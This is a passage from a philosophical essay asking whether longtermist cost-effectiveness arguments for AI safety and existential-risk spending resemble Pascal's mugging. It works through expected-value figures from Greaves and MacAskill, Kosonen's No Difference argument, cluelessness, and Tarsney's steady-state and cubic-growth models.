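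Partial cancellation wouldn't defeat the longtermist argument. Suppose $1 billion of spending on AI safety has a 10 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 9 in a million chance of causing one. The net benefit is 1 in a million, a tenth of Greaves and MacAskill's figure. With 10¹⁴ future lives, each $100 still saves 10 lives in expectation, 400 times as many as bednets. If the two chances were swapped, the spending would do harm on the same scale. The many-muggers reply works against the case for AI safety spending only if people have no idea which chance is larger.

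### Balfour's pint

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), a dialogue by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, brings the mugger back and then removes him. A descendant of Pascal is drinking in a present-day pub when a stranger asks for a pint. This Pascal maximises expected value and cares equally about everyone, including future people. The stranger hands him published work on existential risk. Pascal accepts from it that Earth could remain habitable for a billion years, with about a billion people alive at a time, and that ten quadrillion people could live in the future.

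The mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. Pascal gives this a one in a billion chance. The mugger adds that the brewery also develops vaccines, but is behind on its electricity bill and needs another £2 to finish the only one that would work. Given the plague, Pascal thinks there is a one in a million chance that this is true. Together, the two claims have a one in a quadrillion chance, so the pint is worth:

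10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. The mugger accepts this and cuts the value to 0.1 lives. He calls that 200 days of life, though at his own figure of 20,000 days per life it should be 2,000. The calculation also favors Pascal's objection by leaving out everyone who would live before the later extinction. Saving 0.1 lives with bednets would cost about $400, so Pascal buys the pint.

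Unlike Bostrom's mugger, this one can't raise the stakes, because the size of the future comes from published estimates. One in a million is a high probability for a story told by a stranger who wants a drink, so Pascal might well have given the vaccine story a one in a trillion chance instead. The pint would then have been worth about three minutes of life, and he could reasonably have kept his £2.

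The second half of the dialogue is more troubling. As Pascal turns to leave, the mugger warns him that he will be mugged at every waking moment by "the future of humanity itself", because every action has some chance of contributing to extinction. Pascal should avoid one of two grocery shops, for example, because the drive there passes an important diplomatic building, and he might crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a treaty that would make nuclear war less likely.

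Pascal replies with an equally silly story. The shop near the diplomatic building has soothing blue packaging, while the other uses an aggressive orange. If he helps the blue shop stay in business, a future leader is slightly more likely to shop there and avoid a rash decision. Anyone can invent such stories about either shop, so Pascal thinks the risks balance out and he can choose whichever he likes.

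Greaves and MacAskill give much the same answer, that unforeseeable effects like these roughly cancel. Balfour's mugger objects that rough cancellation isn't enough. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference in extinction risk of one in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸) is worth 200 days of life, before any allowance for later extinction. That is far more than Pascal could gain from cheaper groceries. He would have to keep checking which action was least likely to destroy humanity, and the mugger warns that this action might even be murder.

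The mugger is right about the arithmetic, but he moves too quickly from the actual risks to Pascal's estimates of them. The two routes surely carry slightly different risks. But expected value depends on what Pascal has reason to believe, and if his evidence favours neither route, the expected difference is zero. Hiller and Hasan reject Balfour's conclusion partly for this reason, though they claim such symmetry only for some of his examples. The symmetry is doubtful for the two shops. Driving past an embassy makes hitting an envoy more likely, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the effect of blue packaging exactly offset this. A strict maximiser should probably still prefer one of the shops, by a tiny margin that changes whenever someone thinks of another scenario.

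Small donations have the same problem. A $100 share of asteroid detection has a 1 in 3.6 quintillion chance of preventing extinction, which is smaller than the one in a quintillion difference supposed between two trips to the shops. The accidental effects of making the donation might therefore matter more than its intended effect. The one in a quintillion figure is invented, and nobody knows whether it is too high. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 for AI safety has a chance a million times larger than one in a quintillion. If those figures are anywhere near correct, the donation's intended effect is much larger than accidental effects of that size.

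### Who gains from a high estimate

Even when nobody is making a threat, some people benefit when others take a risk seriously. In a blog post, Cohen makes this complaint about organisations that ask for money to work on AI safety. Karnofsky worried more generally that if donors fund whatever has the highest estimated value, charities have a strong incentive to announce impressive figures and hide details that might undermine them. Researchers may win grants and attention by finding large risks. AI companies may benefit if warnings make their products sound powerful, although the same warnings can lead to regulation.

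Estimates can be inflated without any dishonesty. Suppose ten projects are equally good, and each has an independent estimate that is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. A donor who picks the project with the highest estimate will pick an overestimate unless all ten estimates are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Selection also affects who makes the forecasts. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an EA Forum post, reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. These probabilities are much higher than those in a Pascal's mugging, but people who thought the danger negligible would mostly have chosen other jobs.

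This is a reason to give such testimony less weight, but it doesn't show that the danger is low. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk is still fairly credible, because it is much lower than the 5% that AI researchers gave in the survey they cite, and many of those researchers would lose out if the public became alarmed about their field. Their assumption that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of AI catastrophes is weaker. No survey supports it, and the people who know most about the work are often the ones who would receive the money. If that estimate were 10,000 times too high, spending on bednets would do more good even with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake.

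Even when nobody is making a threat, someone can still raise the payoff until it outweighs the doubt, as the mugger does. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people. The blogger then suggests that even a one in a trillion chance of a far larger population, such as 2 to the power of a quadrillion, would be worth much more.

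Thorstad calls this the naming game, because anyone can name further possibilities with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. The way to answer it is to show that it is implausible, not to name an equally extravagant happier future. In a comment, Chappell replies that such scenarios are far less credible than the hypotheses longtermists rely on, and that he had already made an exception for high stakes that cancel out. He is surely right that credibility varies, but showing that a particular hypothesis is credible enough takes the kind of argument Thorstad is asking for.

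The lack of an adversary defeats one version of the mugging objection. Someone can refuse a stranger in an alley because he is probably lying and will only come back for more, but that reason doesn't apply to funding asteroid detection or alignment research. Removing the adversary doesn't raise the chance of success, though. If a reliable instrument showed the odds in Bostrom's dialogue, giving up the wallet would still have the higher expected value.

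## How small the chance of making a difference is

People who argue about whether longtermism is a mugging often have different probabilities in mind. There are four that matter:

- the chance that a catastrophe will happen if nobody does more to prevent it
- the chance that a large programme, such as $1 billion of research, would prevent it
- the chance that one person's donation or career would prevent it
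- the chance that the future will be enormous if humanity avoids catastrophe

The size of the future is a separate problem, because it affects how much is at stake, not whether anyone can reduce the risk.

The chance that AI safety work makes a difference can be far smaller than the risk it addresses. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a programme would avert one in a billion of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, its chance of making a difference is 1 in 10 billion. A common defence of AI safety work is that it can't be a mugging because the risk is something like 10%, but that figure is only the chance of the catastrophe. Lewis comes close to this defence in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, where he writes that worries about Pascal's mugging are unlikely to apply to attempts to reduce a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

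A high risk helps, because a programme that averts 1% of catastrophes does 100 times as much good against a 10% risk as against a 0.1% risk. Lewis also allows for the work being a few orders of magnitude less effective than people suppose. Still, someone has to show that it isn't many more orders of magnitude less effective, and nobody can show that from the size of the risk.

### The formula

A simple formula keeps these quantities apart:

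lives saved per $100 = *p* × *f* × 10⁻⁷ × *N*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *f* is the share of those catastrophes that $1 billion would avert, and *N* is the number of future lives at stake. Multiplying *p* by *f* gives the chance that $1 billion makes a difference. The 10⁻⁷ is there because $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion. *f* is net of any catastrophes the spending causes, so it can be negative.

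Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, so to beat $1 billion of bednets, *p* × *f* × *N* has to be more than 250,000 lives.

In these terms, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious AI estimate puts *p* at 0.1% and *f* at 1%, so spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference. With *N* at 10¹⁴, that works out to an expected 100 lives saved per $100.

The formula assumes that a small gift achieves its proportional share of what a large one would. Greaves and MacAskill think this is approximately right. Most of the organisations they have in mind accept gifts of any size. They also expect returns to diminish with scale, since sensible funders pay for the best projects first, and in that case a small gift would achieve at least its share. An extra $100 will usually change nothing, but occasionally it will let a research group hire someone. The proportional share is an average over all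 these cases.

### From $1 billion to $10,000

Greaves and MacAskill compare the 1 in 100,000 chance with the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive or a 35-mile cycle ride, which people guard against by wearing seat belts and helmets.

Strictly, this compares a chance of making a difference with a risk of dying. If a belt removes a third of the danger, as they assume elsewhere, wearing one for 500 miles has only a 1 in 3 million chance of saving the driver's life. The correction helps their case, because it means people sensibly act on even smaller chances.

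For an individual, they imagine a $10,000 gift to a $10 billion programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and they put the gift's share of that reduction at 1 in 10 billion. This looks like a mistake, since $10,000 is a millionth of $10 billion and the share would be 1 in 100 billion. Their answer is right for a $1 billion programme, the figure they use for AI in the rest of the paper.

| Chance of making a difference | AI safety spending that buys it | Everyday act with similar odds |
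|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | |
| 1 in 3 million | $33 million | Wearing a seat belt for 500 miles |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | $1 million to $10 million | Casting one vote among 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | $100,000 | Wearing a seat belt for one mile |
| 1 in 10 billion | $10,000 | |
| 1 in a trillion | $100 | |

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the answer is less clear for individuals. They doubt that anyone could find an ordinary decision that relies on odds of 1 in 10 billion without seeming fanatical. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, but they suspect that people do this for reasons other than the tiny chance that it will matter. If the worry about fanaticism is sound, they say, the probabilities may be too small for an individual to act on but not for a society. They are inclined to trust their intuitions about the societal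 case, and cite psychological research suggesting that people handle very low probabilities badly.

A large foundation's chance of making a difference falls in between. Greaves and MacAskill report that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation then focusing on AI risk, was spending under $30 million a year on it. On their figures, a year of its grants had at most about a 1 in 3 million chance of averting a catastrophe, roughly the same as the chance that a seat belt saves its wearer's life on a 500-mile drive.

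The difference between individuals and society only matters to people who think that very small probabilities need special treatment. Someone who simply maximises expected value would favour AI safety in both cases. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, spending $10,000 on AI safety saves 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 for bednets, and the ratio is the same for $1 billion.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an EA Forum essay, objects that wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, so it is more like picking up a free lottery ticket from the ground than giving up something valuable for a remote chance. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a one-in-a-million chance of averting an AI catastrophe costs $100 million, which would instead save 25,000 lives if spent on bednets.

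A defender can answer that the payoff is larger too. For a driver with 50 years left to live, wearing a belt for 500 miles is worth about nine minutes of life, perhaps 200 times the few seconds it takes. For AI safety spending, the ratio of expected lives saved to lives given up is 4,000 to 1 if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. But if the precaution proves unnecessary, the driver has lost a few seconds, while the donor has given up 25,000 lives that the money could have saved elsewhere. The use of seat belts shows that people act on long odds when doing so takes little effort, but not that they would, or should, make a large sacrifice at the same odds.

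### Votes and other shared efforts

Some long shots do take time or effort. Lewis points out that a single signature is very unlikely to decide whether a petition succeeds, and a single marcher is very unlikely to decide whether a protest gets noticed. Building inspectors and airline pilots spend whole careers on precautions that each make a disaster slightly less likely. Lewis thinks work on existential safety could be similar, with many people each lowering a risk a little.

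In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) writes that longtermist projects "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors". He finds it hard to construct a view that rules them out without also ruling out voting, wearing a seat belt or building safer nuclear reactors. But he calls it naive to prioritize preventing extinction even if the chance of success is only one in a quadrillion.

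Greaves and MacAskill use similar examples to argue against the view that tiny expected benefits to each of many people can't create a duty. They describe a Briton in the Second World War deciding whether to fight, and people today deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon footprint. The expected benefit to any other person is tiny, but at least some of these people seem clearly obliged to act. Greaves and MacAskill concede that acting in these cases doesn't require giving up a chance to save many identified lives.

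Voting also differs from AI safety in what the whole group can achieve. One vote has a small chance of being decisive, but if enough of a candidate's supporters turn out, the candidate wins. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, donors who together give $1 billion to AI safety have a 0.001% chance of making a difference to whether there is a catastrophe, and each donor has only a share of that chance.

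### The No Difference argument

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) examines what follows if people should ignore very small probabilities. One consequence might be what she calls the No Difference argument, which holds that a person's chance of affecting whether an existential catastrophe occurs is so small that they should treat it as zero. Using much the same inputs as Greaves and MacAskill, she puts the chance that a $10,000 gift prevents extinction at 1 in 10 billion for AI safety, 1 in 50 trillion for pandemic prevention and 1 in 33,000 trillion for asteroid detection.

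Her AI example has three possible situations: AI causes a catastrophe whatever the donor does, there is no catastrophe whatever the donor does, or the gift prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The third has a 1 in 10 billion chance. A donor who ignores it sees no benefit in the gift. The same money spent on bednets saves at least two lives, so that donor should buy bednets, however large the future might be.

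Kosonen points out that the result depends on how the donor divides the possibilities. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways. If the donor treated each as a separate situation, all of them might be improbable enough to ignore, even if the donor had a good chance of preventing one or another of them. She sees no principled way to divide the possibilities so that the donor would ignore their own influence only when it is tiny.

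In her broader reply, an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it and a small cost to use. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose ten billion people each have a launcher with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the asteroid. If everyone fires, the asteroid has about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through. But if everyone ignores one-in-a-billion chances, each person sees a cost and no benefit, so nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

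Kosonen calls this an Each-We Dilemma, Derek Parfit's term for a case where each person does what a theory recommends and the result is worse by that theory's own standard. She thinks that people who ignore small probabilities can escape it only by considering the whole group's chance of making a difference. For AI, she takes that chance to be at least 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion, which is too large to ignore. So if people should count the group's chance, the No Difference argument fails. Otherwise, ignoring small probabilities allows avoidable disasters, which she thinks makes the practice implausible.

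Considering the group's chance of success rather than each person's doesn't make it reasonable to pay Bostrom's mugger. Even if a googolplex people pay him, the chance that any of them gets the reward remains tiny, because it depends for all of them on whether he has magical powers. Firing more launchers, by contrast, raises the chance of hitting the asteroid because each launcher has its own chance of hitting it.

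As with the launchers, AI safety projects can succeed or fail separately, so funding more of them raises the chance that one works. But as with the mugger, they all depend on some of the same facts, such as whether anyone builds a dangerous system and whether its developers would use a solution if they had one. However many people give, their chance of making a difference can't be larger than *p*, the chance of a catastrophe without their donations.

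On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across causes extinction in the next century is about 1 in 15 billion. Even if all of humanity cooperated on a perfect defence, it would have only that chance of making a difference. Kosonen accepts that there may be existential risks that people should ignore even as a group.

### Why count the group's chance?

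A commenter on *Summary*, an EA Forum post about Kosonen's argument, asks why a consequentialist should care about the group's chance. A donor can give or not give, and the probabilities of each option's possible outcomes for people's welfare already account for what others are likely to do. The group's chance applies to a different option, in which everyone gives, which no single donor can choose. To count that chance, the donor seems to need a reason that isn't about welfare, such as a duty to do one's part.

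Kosonen suggests several possible reasons. Groups may have reasons to act that their members inherit. Rule-consequentialists, who follow the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them, would presumably fire their launchers. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it might recommend that a donor give if giving would be good evidence that many similar people will give too.

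The commenter isn't convinced that rule-consequentialism helps, because no donor gets to choose which rules everyone else follows. The commenter takes evidential decision theory more seriously, but doubts that a donor's choice is good enough evidence about what others will do unless the universe is vast enough to contain a great many similar donors, which the commenter thinks is fairly likely.

This objection seems correct, but it doesn't help someone who ignores small probabilities. A consequentialist who multiplies as usual already has a reason to fire, because if nobody else is going to, a one in a billion chance of saving ten billion people is worth ten lives in expectation. Only someone who ignores that chance needs to appeal to the group's chance instead. Such a person could also accept the dilemma and deny that it refutes their view, so Kosonen hasn't shown that the No Difference argument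 is wrong, only how hard its consequences are to accept.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a compromise in which people ignore small probabilities but judge repeated or collective acts together. On this view, drivers should consider their lifetime risk of dying in a crash, which the essay puts at about 1 in 100, and adopt a policy of wearing a seat belt. Similarly, a $10 donation could be part of a trillion-dollar effort by humanity. A commenter accepts the seat belt argument but rejects the donation argument. The commenter argues that drivers who talk themselves out of wearing a belt today will probably do the same tomorrow, so today's choice affects their total risk, whereas a donor has no similar influence over what the rest of humanity does.

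### Are the numbers invented?

All of this relies on values of *p* and *f* for which there is little hard evidence. A critic could say that longtermists have multiplied guesses and presented the result as a finding. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this complaint, and they give a set of inputs on which their argument fails. With *N* at 10¹⁴ and both *p* and *f* at 0.001%, AI safety spending saves 0.001 lives per $100, a twenty-fifth of what bednets save.

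They call this combination unreasonable, though they accept that the issue is contentious. They don't prove it, but they argue that a set of probabilities can be unreasonable even if nobody has a conclusive argument against it. The table shows the effect of changing each input, with *N* fixed at 10¹⁴.

| *p* | *f* | Chance that $1 billion makes a difference | Lives per $100 | Compared with bednets |
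|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 4,000 times |
| 0.001% | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 4 times |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | One twenty-fifth |
| 10% | 0.0000001% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | One twenty-fifth |

Lowering only one of the cautious inputs to 0.001% isn't enough to make bednets better. The last row shows the 10% risk that almost nobody can do anything about, and it gives the same result as Greaves and MacAskill's failing combination.

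*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) gives a reason to think the failing combination is too low. When someone argues that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than the probability they arrive at. Suppose a sceptic has a model on which *p* is 0.001%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is right. The sceptic's *p* then has to be at least 0.05%, which is 50 times higher. If the sceptic also gives Greaves and MacAskill's *f* a 1% chance of being right, and thinks the spending is otherwise useless, the sceptic's *f* is 0.01%. The formula then gives 0.5 lives per $100, or 20 times as many as bednets.

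Thorstad would ask what the sceptic's 1% is based on. He complains of "manufactured probabilities", which people assign to bold claims without new evidence. There are countless bold claims about the far future, and many contradict each other, so most must have very low probabilities. He also warns that longtermists can rely on such claims only so many times, because each one with a 1% chance of being true cuts the expected benefit by a factor of 100. If *N* is 10¹⁴, AI safety starts out 4,000 times better than bednets. One such cut leaves it 40 times better, and a second leaves it doing less than half as much good as bednets.

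The sceptic can justify 1% for *p* with a survey of researchers, but comparable evidence for *f* is harder to find. A commenter on Lewis's post describes estimating the effect of a year's work on AI safety by multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by an order of magnitude. If all five were ten times too high, the result would be 100,000 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical error would be nearer a factor of 170. AI safety would still beat bednets after correcting for the typical error, but not after correcting for the worst one.

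### When the direction is unclear

These errors only affect how much good the spending does. More seriously, *f* could be negative. Another commenter on Lewis's post lists ways early AI safety research could backfire. It might help people build more capable systems, set a young field on the wrong path, or build the moral mistakes of its time into AI.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes simple from complex uncertainty about an act's consequences. In simple cases, such as an ordinary trip to the shops, the unforeseeable effects cancel out. In complex cases, there are reasons to expect the act to do good and reasons to expect it to do harm, with no obvious way to weigh them. AI safety work seems to be a complex case, but Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be overly pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

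Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, a person should have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. On the usual interpretation, one option is better than another only if it does better across the whole range. Suppose that *p* is 0.1%, *N* is 10¹⁴, and someone's range for *f* runs from 0.001% to 1%. AI safety then saves between 0.1 and 100 lives per $100, and beats bednets across that range. If the range for *f* starts at −0.001% instead, the result runs from −0.1 to 100 lives, and neither option is better than the other. So a critic only has to show that a reasonable range includes some small chance of net harm.

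Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable range of estimates includes even 0.001 lives per $100, the figure from their failing combination. They admit this is less clear than their claim that nobody should adopt 0.001 as a single best estimate.

*Should you go with your best guess?* supports the critic, arguing that it can be rational to leave some beliefs indeterminate and that people may have no reason to regard the expected effects of most interventions on the far future as good, bad or exactly neutral.

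Chappell's approach may not avoid this problem. In the comments on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, one suggestion is that if a person gives some weight to views on which we are clueless and some to views on which sensible actions have good long-term effects, the positive views determine what to do. The reply is that this works for single numbers but not for ranges. Suppose one view puts the benefit of an action at 100 lives, and another puts it anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Giving them equal weight produces a range from −450 to 550, so it is still unclear whether the action does more good than harm, and a small extra benefit wouldn't settle it.

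People can also be clueless about whether a long future would be good. The benefit of each of the *N* lives in the formula might then be close to zero, or negative. *Axiological Cluelessness*, a recent preprint, finds that under a strong form of this uncertainty, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. The uncertainty affects efforts to prevent extinction more than efforts to prevent a badly run future, because, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, improving such a future is worthwhile even if the future as a whole is bad.

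Some people dislike unknown odds as such. In a standard experiment, many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. A donor with this preference might choose bednets because their effects are better known. Greaves and MacAskill think the preference is irrational, but that an altruist who has it should apply it to how the world turns out rather than to their own contribution. They imagine someone who will already win $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black guarantees them $100, even though the odds of that bet alone are less certain than those of a bet on the 50-50 urn. Similarly, the probability of extinction is already uncertain, and funding pandemic preparedness needn't make it more so.

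Cluelessness does not clearly favour bednets either. The figure of 0.025 lives per $100 leaves out the later effects of saving those people, including their descendants and their influence on the economy and politics. Greaves and MacAskill exclude these effects deliberately, and say it is possible, though unlikely, that bednets are the best way to improve the far future. If AI safety should not be ranked above bednets because the range for its effects crosses zero, the same problem may apply to bednets once their long-run effects are counted. A donor can avoid this by counting only near-future effects, but would need a reason to ignore the rest.

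Greaves and MacAskill also suggest funding research into which interventions work. Even if nothing available today beats bednets, researchers might find something that does, and their work would be valuable if later funders acted on it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks *p* and *f* are uncertain but can be estimated better, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the direction of long-run effects can't be known, since on that view more research might never narrow the range enough to exclude harm.

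## How much of the case rests on an unlikely, enormous future

The comparisons so far mostly use 10¹⁴ for the number of future lives, *N*. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, ten billion times larger, and most of the extra lives are in futures that may well never happen. Critics can therefore object to a second tiny probability. Even if $1 billion had a good chance of preventing a catastrophe, the case for spending it might still depend on a remote possibility that humanity will fill the galaxy.

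### From 10¹⁴ lives to 10⁴⁵

There are several ways to guess how long humanity might last. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate, based on how long our species has already survived, of at least 87,000 more years if natural hazards are the only threat. The average mammal species lasts an estimated 0.5 to 6 million years, and Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. They also cite a United Nations projection that the world's population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

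They then set out six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. "Digital life" here means conscious minds running on computers.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
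| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

*N* is a probability-weighted average over such scenarios, so a small chance of an enormous future can raise it by a much larger factor than a substantial chance of no future lowers it. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average. But if someone expects 10 billion lives per century for a million years, adding a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years makes the average about 100 times larger.

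The effect is extreme with the galaxy. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10³⁶ = 10³² lives. If the other 99.99% goes to the first row of the table, it adds 10¹⁴ lives, a quintillionth of the total, so the future this person considers almost certain has practically no effect on the average. Cutting the 0.01% chance to one in a million would still leave 10³⁰ lives.

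Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴, but they sympathise with the worry that the argument would then depend entirely on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. They therefore repeat their calculations with two smaller numbers. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, comes from assigning a one in a billion chance to the Solar System scenario without digital life, and no chance to anything larger. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, leaves out both space settlement and digital minds.

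Whether the main estimate is Pascalian depends on which future its lives come from. A one in a trillion chance of the biological Milky Way scenario is enough to give 10²⁴ expected lives, but so is a 0.1% chance of settling the Solar System. The chance of a large future also has to be multiplied by the chance that a donation makes a difference. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, giving $100 to AI safety has a one in a trillion chance of averting a catastrophe. If humanity then has a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way, the donor has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of bringing about the future that supplies nearly all the expected value, the same odds Pascal gives Bostrom's mugger of keeping his promise.

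Greaves and MacAskill argue that the large scenarios aren't so improbable, since science has found no obstacle to them. They ask which would surprise you more, winning the lottery or learning that our descendants had spread across many solar systems. Most people would probably find the lottery win more surprising, which suggests that they give space settlement odds better than one in ten million. But the table describes a galaxy populated to full capacity for trillions of years, which is a much more specific claim than the one in the thought experiment.

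Birth rates are one reason to doubt that the future population will be enormous. Fertility has fallen as countries have grown richer, and demographers' best models now project that the population will eventually shrink, so it may never approach what the available resources could support. Defenders reply that today's low fertility is weak evidence about the distant future, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population and some people already want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Both replies seem to be reasonable grounds for not dismissing a large population, but neither shows that one is likely. The digital scenarios also require that such minds be conscious and that their lives matter morally.

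### Tarsney's two models

Preventing one catastrophe doesn't guarantee humanity a long future, because something else may destroy it later. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) accounts for this risk when he compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

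To estimate how small the effect is, he supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total, so he gives the research a 1 in 50 trillion chance of making the difference. He considers this figure almost certainly far too pessimistic, and chose it to make the case for longtermism harder. Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures imply a 1 in 100 million chance for the same money, which is 500,000 times higher.

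Tarsney then asks how long it would keep mattering whether humanity survived the first thousand years. It would stop mattering if a later catastrophe destroyed the civilisation that the research had saved, or if, after human extinction, another intelligent species evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and took humanity's place. Tarsney calls the expected number of these events per year *r* and assumes it stays constant. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is then e^(−*rt*), so *r* works like a discount rate, even though he gives a future person's welfare the same weight as anyone else's.

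His steady state model assumes that humanity stays on Earth and produces about as much welfare as it does today, 6 billion years of healthy life every year. The expected benefit of the research is then approximately:

(1 in 50 trillion × 6 billion) ÷ *r* = 0.00012 ÷ *r* years of healthy life

Each year that the effect lasts is worth 0.00012 years of healthy life in expectation, or about one hour. To match the 10,000 years from public health, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average, which requires *r* to be below about 0.000000012. Tarsney finds this extremely demanding, because the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed it. Even with *r* at zero, the research does only six times as much good as public health, because he assumes that Earth becomes uninhabitable after 500 million years.

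His cubic growth model assumes that humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years and spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume of settled space grows with the cube of time. Each star supports an average of 300 million people, and there are so many stars that the threshold for *r* rises to about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

| *r* per year | Average time between events | Benefit relative to public health, Earth only | Benefit relative to public health, with space settlement |
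|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

*r* falls tenfold between the second and third rows. If humanity settles space, this makes the research 10,000 times more valuable, because the effect lasts ten times longer and settlers reach a thousand times as many stars in that time. If humanity stays on Earth, the same fall makes the research only ten times more valuable.

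A rate of 0.000135 is a risk of about 1.3% per century, starting around the year 3000. Tarsney thinks that is towards the high end of what is plausible for the long run, so the research may well pass, though he doesn't consider this obvious. Passing also doesn't depend on benefits trillions of years away. When *r* is 0.00001, nearly all the benefit arrives within the first one or two million years.

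The Earth-only result also looks much better with less cautious inputs. If $1 million buys a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference, and future civilisation produces 100 times as much welfare as today's, *r* only has to stay below about 0.006. Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate gives the same threshold without any growth in welfare, provided that nothing else destroys humanity in the first thousand years. A rate of 0.006 means a 45% risk of a nullifying event every century. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of disaster this century only slightly higher, at 50%, and that is the most pessimistic published estimate Tarsney knows of. So the longtermist argument needs space settlement only if the chance of making a difference is very low.

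### Where a hundred-billion-fold advantage comes from

Nobody knows the true value of *r*, or whether humanity will leave Earth. Tarsney therefore proposes assuming at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement and, if that happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is no more than one in a million. The chance that both hold is then at least one in a million. Multiplying the 47 million in the table by that minimum makes the pandemic research about 47 times as good as public health.

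Thornley's *Summary* of the paper highlights a more dramatic combination. Tarsney adds a one in a million chance that settlers surround stars with Dyson spheres, structures that capture nearly all of a star's energy, and use the power to run simulated minds. An average star could then support 10²⁵ lives at a time. The three assumptions together have a probability of:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

Even at odds of one in a trillion, this scenario makes the research more than a hundred billion times as good as public health. (Tarsney seems to have made a tenfold error in converting the 10²⁵ lives into his units, so the advantage should be over a trillion.) Those odds don't include the chance that the $1 million makes a difference. With both included, the probability that the research saves humanity and that humanity then builds this future is about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵, some five billion times smaller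 than the chance Pascal gave the mugger.

The minimum probabilities are judgement calls, as Tarsney acknowledges. One reviewer of his paper suggested that the chance of Dyson spheres and very fast space travel might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution negligible. Tarsney thinks that figure is overconfident, since both seem technically feasible and future people would have reasons to want the resources. He seems right, but that doesn't show the chance is as high as one in a million.

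A reader can also be more optimistic than Tarsney's minimums. If they give space settlement a 10% chance, and a low *r* a 10% chance if settlement happens, the research is about 470,000 times as good as public health, even without assuming any Dyson spheres. Most of that advantage comes from a future with a 1% probability.

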